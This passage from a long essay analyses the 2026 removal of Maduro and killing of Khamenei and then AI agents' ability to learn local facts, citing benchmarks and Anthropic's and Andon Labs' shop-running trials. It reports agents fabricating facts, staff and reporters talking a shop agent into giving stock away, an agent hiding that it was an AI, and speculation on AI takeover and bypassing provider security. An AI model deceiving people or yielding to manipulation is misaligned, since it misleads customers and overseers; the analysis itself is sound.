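Americans can check from Washington whether Rodríguez has complied with demands like these, but it is much harder to find out what a provincial official does with money after a bank releases it, or whether the police in a distant town obey the ministry. Venezuela's records may also be unsafe to use. The Chinese company ZTE built a database to help the government control the population, and Just Security warns that Chinese and Russian technology in Venezuela may let those states observe American intelligence operations.

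Washington has also had to prop up the government it works through. After two earthquakes in June, the United States sent 900 military personnel and crates of cash, and committed nearly $400 million in aid. American officials refused to help Machado, still the country's most popular politician, return from exile because they feared unrest. Threatening to remove Rodríguez becomes harder as they depend more on her to prevent disorder.

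Rubio's stated plan is to revive the economy, stabilise the country and then move it to democracy. When the New York Times asked Rodríguez in May when elections would be held, she answered, "I don't know. Sometime." Some analysts think she is trying to outlast Trump's presidency. But Runrun.es reports her saying in November that the transition to democracy had not been a priority so far, so she may simply not have faced much pressure. Oil results were also modest by July, when most new energy and mining announcements only outlined possible investments. Vigil (2026), in *Trump’s Venezuela Policy Isn’t Any Clearer a Month After Maduro’s Capture*, had judged much of the American plan improvised, apart from the control of oil sales.

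### The killing of Khamenei

Khamenei was harder to reach than Maduro. He had become reclusive after a twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, and the bunker under his compound was so deep that its lift took more than five minutes to reach the bottom. The CIA tracked him for months and learned that he would attend a meeting of senior officials. The attackers timed their opening strikes for that meeting, and Israeli jets hit the compound with about thirty precision weapons. Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) dates his death to the first hour of the war. The opening attacks killed more than 40 Iranian officials.

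Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on Iranians to take over their government. Israeli hackers broke into a prayer app with over five million downloads and used it to urge soldiers to lay down their weapons and join the opposition. If Singh is right about coups, then to work, the messages had to convince soldiers that their colleagues would join too. But the messages came from the enemy during an air raid and did not name an Iranian force that was about to win.

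Iran began firing ballistic missiles at Israel and several Gulf states less than two and a half hours after the strike on Khamenei. The next day an interim council of the president, the chief justice and a senior cleric took over his duties, as the constitution provides. On 8 March, eight days after the killing, the clerical assembly that appoints the supreme leader chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Israel killed Ali Larijani, the head of Iran's top security council, on 17 March.

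In March Trump claimed to have achieved "regime change", but Al-Monitor notes that Iran rapidly replaced its dead leaders and kept fighting. By mid-June the state had managed for three months under Mojtaba Khamenei, who had reportedly been injured and had still not appeared in public.

### Why the Iranian state survived

The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that killing leaders seldom paralyses an army. A modern war is too complicated for anyone to direct moment by moment from the capital, so even a dictatorship has to let commanders in the field decide. They need only brief orders from above, which can reach them through several channels. Pape's example is Stalin's high command, which knew too little from the rear and so sent representatives to the front with authority to take charge. Majid Yeganeh applies Pape's argument to Iran in *Why Decapitation Doesn’t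 Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (2026).

Iran's armed forces had adopted a decentralised defence strategy before the war, and power was spread across the Revolutionary Guards, the regular army, the security agencies and the civilian government. Yeganeh also cites the Taliban, who replaced their leader after an American drone killed him in 2016 and took Kabul five years later. That comparison is weaker, because an insurgent movement expects to lose commanders and has no ministries to run.

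The attackers also had no organised force inside Iran ready to take power. Many Iranians celebrated Khamenei's death in the streets, but security forces shot at some of them. The government had killed thousands of protesters during the previous winter, so people knew they might be killed if they rose up. The regime's opponents still needed weapons, leaders or defecting soldiers to overthrow it.

In March 2026 Pape warned that precise weapons do not give an attacker precise control over political results. A missile can hit the intended room, but its target's successors may become more willing to fight. Foreign attacks can strengthen nationalism and make compromise dangerous for politicians at home. Khamenei's funeral in July provided some evidence of this. *Iran's hardliners warn of a 'coup' as US truce comes under pressure* (Salem, 2026) describes mourners chanting "death to the compromiser"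 at President Masoud Pezeshkian as he walked beside the coffin. The mourners hardly represented all Iranians, but a president negotiating with the United States had to take their hostility seriously.

Iran could also hurt its attackers' economies. It blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf, and caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. The attackers had killed Iran's leader, but the country's surviving commanders still controlled the strait.

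### Whether the war has ended

Accounts of when the war ended differ because the two sides stopped and restarted the fighting several times.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| 8 April | A two-week ceasefire begins |
| Mid-April | Talks in Islamabad fail, and the US Navy blockades Iran |
| 21 April | Trump extends the ceasefire indefinitely |
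| 17 June | The American and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum to end the war |
| 28 June | After new attacks, both sides agree to stop again |
| 8 July | The ceasefire collapses after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz |
| 27 July | Both sides have paused their attacks, and mediators report progress |

By mid-April the fighting had killed at least 3,000 people in Iran, more than 2,100 in Lebanon and 23 in Israel, along with 13 American service members, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Iran latest* (2026).

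Al-Monitor's *Iran says deal to end Mideast war 'declaration of US defeat'* (2026) treated the June agreement as the end of the war. That was reasonable at the time, but on 10 July Trump declared the ceasefire over while agreeing to more talks, as The Straits Times' *Trump: US agrees to Iran talks, ceasefire over* (2026) reported. Magdy and Becatoros's *Mediators see progress in efforts to halt Iran war* (2026) reported a pause later that month, along with scattered attacks by armed groups elsewhere in the region. At the end of September, Yeganeh still described the war as continuing.

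In early December 2026 the conflict was unresolved, and the government that the United States and Israel had hoped to bring down was still in power. The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz continued, and the United States was leading a campaign to isolate Iran economically. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen had begun an offensive in September and attacked Saudi Arabia in October.

### The record of imposed regime change

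Governments have often removed foreign leaders, with poor results on average. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes examined about 120 such removals over roughly two centuries. He found that they made civil war more likely and that the new leaders were more likely to lose power violently. He also found that the removals did not make later conflict between the intervening and target states less likely.

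Downes gives two main reasons. An invasion can break up the defeated army, which leaves trained and armed men with nobody to command or pay them. A leader who owes their position to foreigners also has to satisfy both the foreigners and the people at home, and the two groups often want opposite things. The people may revolt if the leader sides with the foreigners, but the foreigners may intervene again if the leader doesn't.

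The United States avoided the first danger in Venezuela by leaving Maduro's army in place. Rodríguez still faces the second. According to Runrun.es, she says she will keep and extend the economic model of Chavismo, the socialist movement that Maduro led. But the National Assembly has opened electricity distribution to private companies, and the United States has gained preferential rights in 17 oilfields through an opaque concession.

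In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 twentieth-century cases to see whether imposed regime change produces democracy. Even interveners that sponsored elections and other reforms had little success unless the country was already fairly rich and socially homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. Venezuela had decades of elected governments before Maduro, so its prospects may be better than most, although economic collapse has driven nearly eight million people abroad since 2014.

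These averages may overstate how often intervention causes civil war, because foreign powers often intervene in countries that are already unstable, and some of those countries would have had civil wars anyway. Iran also fits the category poorly, because the attackers killed its leader but Iranian clerics chose the next one. In Venezuela, the United States changed the president and kept most of the regime.

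### Explaining the different results

Both governments survived the loss of their leaders, but only Venezuela's began taking instructions from Washington, possibly because the Americans knew of a suitable successor there. The CIA's assessment probably saved them from backing Machado and then discovering that the army would not obey her. They could not learn from it whether Rodríguez would accept their terms, and may have found out only by threatening her.

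In Iran, by contrast, the attackers killed dozens of senior officials, possibly including people who could have negotiated a settlement and made others follow it. Trump said on 23 March that the United States was talking to "a top person" in Iran, but Iran's foreign ministry said it was only reviewing American proposals sent through mediators. If the Americans did have a willing partner, that person could not make the country accept a settlement.

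The structure of the two states may also matter, but the contrast is easy to overstate. Venezuela, too, had generals, a ruling party and security services that continued without Maduro. The larger difference was in each state's leverage against the United States. Venezuela depended on oil exports that American ships and sanctions could block, while Iran had missiles within range of American bases and could close the Strait of Hormuz.

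The threat of more force also worked differently in the two countries. Rodríguez had just seen American troops take her president from his home, and their ships were still offshore. Iranian leaders had even less reason to doubt the threat, since the United States was already bombing them. But a threat works only if people believe that giving in will make them safer. Rubio offered Rodríguez a way to stay in government. Trump and Netanyahu had called for the overthrow of the Iranian regime and attacked while the United States was negotiating with it. A new supreme leader could easily have concluded that concessions would only invite further demands.

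This difference in what the surviving leaders stood to gain seems to best explain the first few weeks. Later, the cost of the war probably weakened American threats as well. The US Department of Defense put its military spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November. That month, Trump's party lost control of Congress in elections that many observers thought the war had helped to decide.

Two cases cannot show how much each factor contributed, because too many things differed. The Americans took one man from Venezuela alive and left his deputies unharmed, while the attackers in Iran killed much of the leadership. The attackers also demanded obedience from Venezuela's government but the end of Iran's. A better test would be a raid like the one in Caracas against a country that could retaliate as Iran did, or a strike like the one in Tehran after a deputy had secretly agreed to cooperate.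 Venezuela's result is also provisional, since less than a year has passed and many imposed leaders have lost power only after several years.

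## AI agents that must find out local facts

Most local facts are easier to get than Nicolás Maduro's movements, which took the CIA months of spying to learn. A town council publishes its parking fees, and a shop's customers will usually say what they want to buy. During 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how well AI agents can find out both kinds of fact. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a search engine, email or an ordering system.

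Agents need these tools partly because language models store rare facts poorly. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers very slightly after each piece of text, so that it predicts the next word better. A fact that appears in thousands of documents causes thousands of these adjustments, but a fact from a single council notice causes only a few, which later text can easily undo. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered factual questions much more accurately when many training documents mentioned the subject and the answer together. Larger models did better, but still had trouble with rare facts. A model that can find the council notice by searching doesn't need to have stored the fact.

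### Facts that somebody has published

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, tested ten agents on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Every answer came from one of 576 official web pages, a third each from federal, state or provincial, and local governments. An agent had to pick exactly the right options out of eight. It could search in up to three rounds and retrieve up to ten pages.

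The agents averaged 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. Scores varied less by country, averaging 63.4% for the United States, 62.0% for Australia and 59.1% for Canada. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3% overall. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions.

To find out why the agents failed, Liu and colleagues gave each model the right page for every question it had missed. The models then answered at least 95% of these questions correctly, so they could nearly always understand the page when given it. In about 35% of the failures, the agent had answered from memory without searching, and in about 38% it had searched but missed the right page. In most of the rest, it had found the page but still chosen the wrong options.

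Some agents failed to search when they needed to. Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 28% of the local questions, the ones its memory was least likely to cover. GPT-5.4 searched for 93% of the local questions and 40% of the federal ones, and did slightly better on the local ones. But searching alone wasn't enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched almost every time and still scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones.

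*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on public facts that are harder to find than official pages. Native or highly proficient speakers of 13 languages wrote the 423 questions, starting each from an obscure fact that takes several steps to find. One German question begins with a video of somebody playing a truck-driving game. The agent has to identify the real street the game imitates, find the bank there and look up a detail in the bank's pay report for 2010.

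The best of five models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 31.7% of these questions. All five failed on 244 of them when they used their providers' own search tools. People found the questions hard too. Native speakers tried 30 of them without AI help and could give up after an hour:

| Language | Correct answers by people | Correct answers by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Median time people spent |
|---|---|---|---|
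| Indonesian | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 35 minutes |
| Thai | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60 minutes |
| Vietnamese | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 58 minutes |

The people and the model answered eight of the same questions, and between them they answered 20 of the 30. With only ten questions in each language, the differences between languages mean little. Aji and colleagues also warn that the writers in some languages may have set harder questions.

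A translated test avoids that problem because the tasks stay the same. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) uses an existing English test for agents, machine-translated into ten other languages. Seven agents scored between 8.8 and 18.4 points lower than in English, and larger models did not close the gap. The agents struggled mainly with coordinating their tools, and much less with numerical reasoning. Bad translation could explain only a small part of the difference. In *BabelArena* (2026), which covers 23 languages, tool use accounted for a larger share of agents' errors in languages with little digital text. Agents also needed up to twice as much input for the same task in those languages, which makes searching in them slower and more expensive.

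The language of the evidence also matters. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept the questions in English but spread the supporting documents over 12 languages. The search tools then found less of the evidence, and the agents cited it less reliably.

Language may not fully explain weak local performance. *Can We Trust AI Agents in the Supermarket?* (2026) describes two shopping agents that had to judge sugar content from product pictures. Both were right 89% of the time for products from Australia, the United States and Kazakhstan. For Swedish products, they were right 57% and 62% of the time, close to guessing, although one of the agents was Swedish. Each agent made only 21 choices about Swedish products, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

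None of these tests included the strongest models available in December 2026, so current agents would probably score higher. A more lasting limitation is that every question has a published answer. Aji and colleagues deliberately left out private individuals and anything behind a login. An agent that answered all their questions might still be unable to find out who settles disputes in a village.

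### Customers who talk the shopkeeper down

A shopkeeper has to learn from customers what they will buy and how much they will pay, and they may have reasons to mislead him. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The model chose the stock, set prices and used the company's chat system to talk to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and, without the model's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

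Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two firms that specialised in Dutch products. It was much worse at judging what customers told it. They talked it into discount codes, then used the codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted cubes too, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

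Some of the false information came from the model itself. For a while, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also made up a conversation about deliveries with an invented Andon Labs employee called Sarah. An agent that lacks local knowledge needs to check its own notes as well as what people tell it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records about its customers and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so the results don't show how much each change helped, but it thought the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes.

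Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to stop Claudius from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so its approval was weak evidence that a decision was sound, just as agreement among Germany's spies in Britain was weak evidence that their reports were true.

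Employees could still deceive Claudius about simple things. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, a staff member said that an entire part of the company had voted for one suggestion. Claudius believed this without evidence and eventually announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the real chief executive. Only people in the office knew how the staff had voted, but Claudius could have asked a few of the supposed voters. Another time, it was about to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius could have found that law by searching.

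Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the system. The reporters got an agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

These customers were harder to deal with than most because they enjoyed fooling the shopkeeper and risked nothing if it caught them. But their deceptions were easy to discover afterwards because Anthropic could read the chat messages, whereas villagers who hide grain from a tax collector leave no such record. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so readily because it was trained to be helpful. Neither phase used a model trained to run a shop or added new defences against manipulation, so the trial can't show how well a more suspicious agent would do.

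### A café in Stockholm and a store in San Francisco

Andon Labs has since let agents manage whole businesses. In mid-April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. According to Fortune (2026), the agent also advertised for a barista, read applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. These tasks required facts about Stockholm, but they mostly followed written procedures.

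Mona did worse with facts about its own kitchen. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It sometimes ordered too much bread, and sometimes ordered it too late for the baristas to make sandwiches.

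Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought Mona reordered things because it had forgotten earlier orders. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so older messages eventually drop out. Better record-keeping might fix that, as it helped Claudius, but forgetting doesn't explain the eggs. The baristas were honest, worked for Mona and would have told it about the stove if it had asked. An agent can acquire knowledge on demand only if it notices that it is missing something, and Mona apparently didn't. The agents that answered questions about local government from memory made much the same mistake.

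Neither business has done well financially. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, after large one-time costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the model cost at least as much to run as the café earned. But many cafés with human managers also lose money, and no human manager ran a similar café with the same budget for comparison.

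The San Francisco store, Andon Market, was also losing money when a reporter visited in September. Its manager, Luna, is an AI agent that uses Claude models. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, it admitted to job candidates and suppliers that it was an AI only under pressure, for instance when candidates asked it to turn on its camera. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how openly people will talk to something they know is a machine.

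In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that people reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. So in both businesses the agent could rely on a company with staff, a legal identity and people who corrected its mistakes.

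### When local knowledge can move to the centre

If an AI agent could learn what every café manager knows, a chain might no longer need to leave decisions to its managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built an economic model of this in 2025. They ask who should own, and so control, the cafés if everyone involved wants the business to create as much value as possible.

In the simplest version, a head office works with two managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, and head office can put effort into its own work. No contract can specify all this effort in advance, so how hard each of them tries depends on how much of the gain they expect to get when they bargain over it later. Owning the café helps a manager bargain, because he could carry on without head office if they failed to agree.

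Two numbers describe the business:

- **λ (lambda)** is the gain from coordination. It is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when head office directs both cafés together instead of just his. It is at least 1.
- **α (alpha)** is what a manager achieves alone. It is the value of his extra effort when he runs his café by himself, as a fraction of its value when he works with head office. It lies between 0 and 1.

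In the model, each party's share of the gains is what they add on joining the business, averaged over the six orders in which the three could join. A manager joins before head office in three of these orders, and then he adds only what he can achieve alone, which is nothing if he doesn't own his café. In one order, he joins after head office but before the other manager. In the remaining two, he joins last, and it makes no difference who owns what.

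If a manager's extra effort is worth 1 when he and head office run his café together, the part of his incentive that depends on ownership is:

- λ/6 if head office owns both cafés
- 1/6 + α/2 if he owns his own

Multiplying both by six shows that central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. A manager who can achieve half as much alone (α = 0.5) will work harder under central ownership only if coordination makes his effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. If he can achieve nothing alone (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough.

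The condition is sufficient for central ownership to create more value, but not necessary. Central ownership can also create more value when λ is below 2.5, because head office always has a stronger incentive to work when it owns everything.

This calculation assumes that head office can use a café without its manager's knowledge. Hayek objected that it often can't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent his view by assuming that a café is worthless to anyone without its local knowledge, which only the manager can have. Owning the second café then gives head office no advantage in bargaining with the first manager, and taking away his café only weakens his reason to work. Local ownership is therefore always better under these assumptions. But if AI can turn a manager's knowledge into data, that knowledge can move to head office along with the ovens, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

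AI could also help a head office that has the data but can't process it all. For a chain of N similar cafés whose head office can handle only K of them, central ownership is better if λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α = 0.5, λ has to exceed about 7.6 if head office can handle 20 of them, but only about 1.5 if AI lets it handle all 100.

Some shops lost their independence this way long before language models existed. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The shop managers' job was to carry out the plan. Head office could work this way because the shops sold the same few products and sent it their sales figures. A similar system would have stopped Mona from ordering eggs only if somebody had recorded which branches had a stove.

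Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect limits to centralisation. They list rare situations with little data, unusual personal tastes, skills such as reading faces, and laws that keep people in charge of certain decisions. They think most of the technical limits will matter less as AI improves.

Their model concerns efficient ownership and doesn't directly cover seizing power. In it, the parties agree on who will own what, each gets a share of the gains, and nobody lies about local facts such as the neighbourhood's taste in cakes. A conqueror makes that choice alone, and the people he has conquered may prefer to destroy or falsify what they know.

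### Knowledge that may stay where it is

Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues that much tacit knowledge can't become data. It describes a bank manager who meets a local businessman about extending his loan and senses that something is wrong. She responds to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved in the past, but she couldn't list these signs. A bank could record the meeting and train a model on many similar ones. But someone would first have to decide what to record, and might leave out the pause or handshake that mattered.

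The essay concedes that people once said something similar about driving, and cars now drive themselves. It answers that driving is mainly seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager has to interpret another person's intentions. She also knows the town, and her own reputation suffers if she is wrong.

This shows that a bank would find it hard to copy what she knows, but not that it needs to. If the bank only wants to know which borrowers will repay, a model trained on thousands of past loans might predict that as well as she does, using quite different signs. The reply is stronger in unusual cases, where there are few past outcomes to learn from, and in cases where an outsider needs people to accept a decision.

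The essay also argues that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's surveys found no demand for a cassette player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway, and customers wanted it. Sony could not have discovered this demand by getting better at collecting existing facts. An AI company could still have learned of it the way Sony did, by launching the product.

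In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) also doubt that a central AI could run society well, because so much information is missing from the internet. Collecting it, they write, would require "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person", and people have long resisted such surveillance. But they add in a footnote that an AI could take over the world without being able to run it well, just as many governments mismanage the territory they rule. They can therefore accept Hayek's argument and still worry about a takeover.

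### Facts about the future

Even perfect knowledge of the present would leave much of the future uncertain. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this argument on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially until forecasts become useless. Weather forecasts for the first few days have steadily improved, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the average weather for that date.

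The effect severely limits what extra intelligence can achieve. Suppose the error doubles every day. A forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately can predict only about ten days further ahead, because doubling ten times multiplies an error by 1,024. No amount of computing power removes this limit, because nobody can measure the starting conditions perfectly.

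Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, although it isn't clear how much this affects what a person does. If the effect is large, even a superintelligence could not be sure how someone would respond to what it said, which would make long-term manipulation harder.

Readers replied that an agent can often control a system without predicting it. A skilled pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. A ruler who can't predict which district will rebel might keep troops close to all of them. Another reader pointed out that an agent soon loses control of a chaotic system if it loses contact with it, and that other people nearby may counteract the agent's influence much faster than it can act.

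The argument matters less for most of the local facts in this debate, such as who owns a field or who owes money to whom, because they are already settled and somebody knows them. It matters more for questions such as whether a garrison will fight. If the FSB had polled ten times as many Ukrainians before the 2022 invasion, it might only have got a more precise average of their guesses.

### Millions of conversations

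In some ways, AI systems are much better placed than any earlier outsider. Cortés and most British officers in south-eastern Nigeria needed interpreters. A single AI model can converse in any major language, though the tests above suggest it will work less reliably outside English. It can also hold many conversations at once.

AI agents could question far more people than human interviewers could in the same time. The Afghan district of Nawa had about 70,000 people. Interviewing each of them for half an hour would take 35,000 hours, or more than 17 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. A thousand copies of a model could do it in 35 hours. They could also compare every answer with all the others and return to anyone whose story didn't fit. Kokotajlo's conquistadors learned quickly by human standards, but they could not have collected and compared information on this scale.

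It is less clear how much an outsider would learn from all those conversations. More interviewers would not have made the farmers of Nawa feel safe enough to talk. People can also agree on a story, and an agent that interviewed all 70,000 might then hear the same lie thousands of times. Human tax collectors differ in what they will believe, but the copies all run on one model, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the others, and people can tell each other about it.

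Personal agents may be a better source than interviews. By late 2026 millions of people had given them access to their email and other accounts so the agents could answer messages, make appointments and buy things. These accounts contain a lot of long-tail knowledge, such as who has fallen out with whom and which customer always pays late. Most of it is more trustworthy than an answer to a stranger's question, because people wrote it to each other for their own purposes. People may write more carefully if they think someone else is reading.

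Copies of the same model don't share everything they read, though. Suppose a shopkeeper's agent reads a message showing that the local police chief owes the shopkeeper money. That copy of the model has access to this fact at least until the task ends, and later if it saved a note, but a copy working for a neighbour at the same time does not.

The underlying model doesn't learn about the debt either. Its internal numbers normally stay the same while people use it, and would change only if the developer later trained it on the shopkeeper's messages. Even then, the model might not retain a fact that appeared only once, for the same reason that models forget council notices.

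But the service's provider may store data from both neighbours and could search all of it, as far as its contracts, security design and the law allow. A government might also demand access, as the US Treasury did with SWIFT. A model could use this combined knowledge only if the provider gave it access, if copies of the model could pass information to one another, or if it got past the provider's security.

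People who expect AI systems to know everyone's business because everyone uses them should say who would hold that knowledge. At present it would mostly be the provider, a company with employees, regulators and competitors. Its knowledge would also be very uneven. It might have years of messages from a lawyer in the capital and nothing from a village headman who settles disputes in person and has never used an agent.
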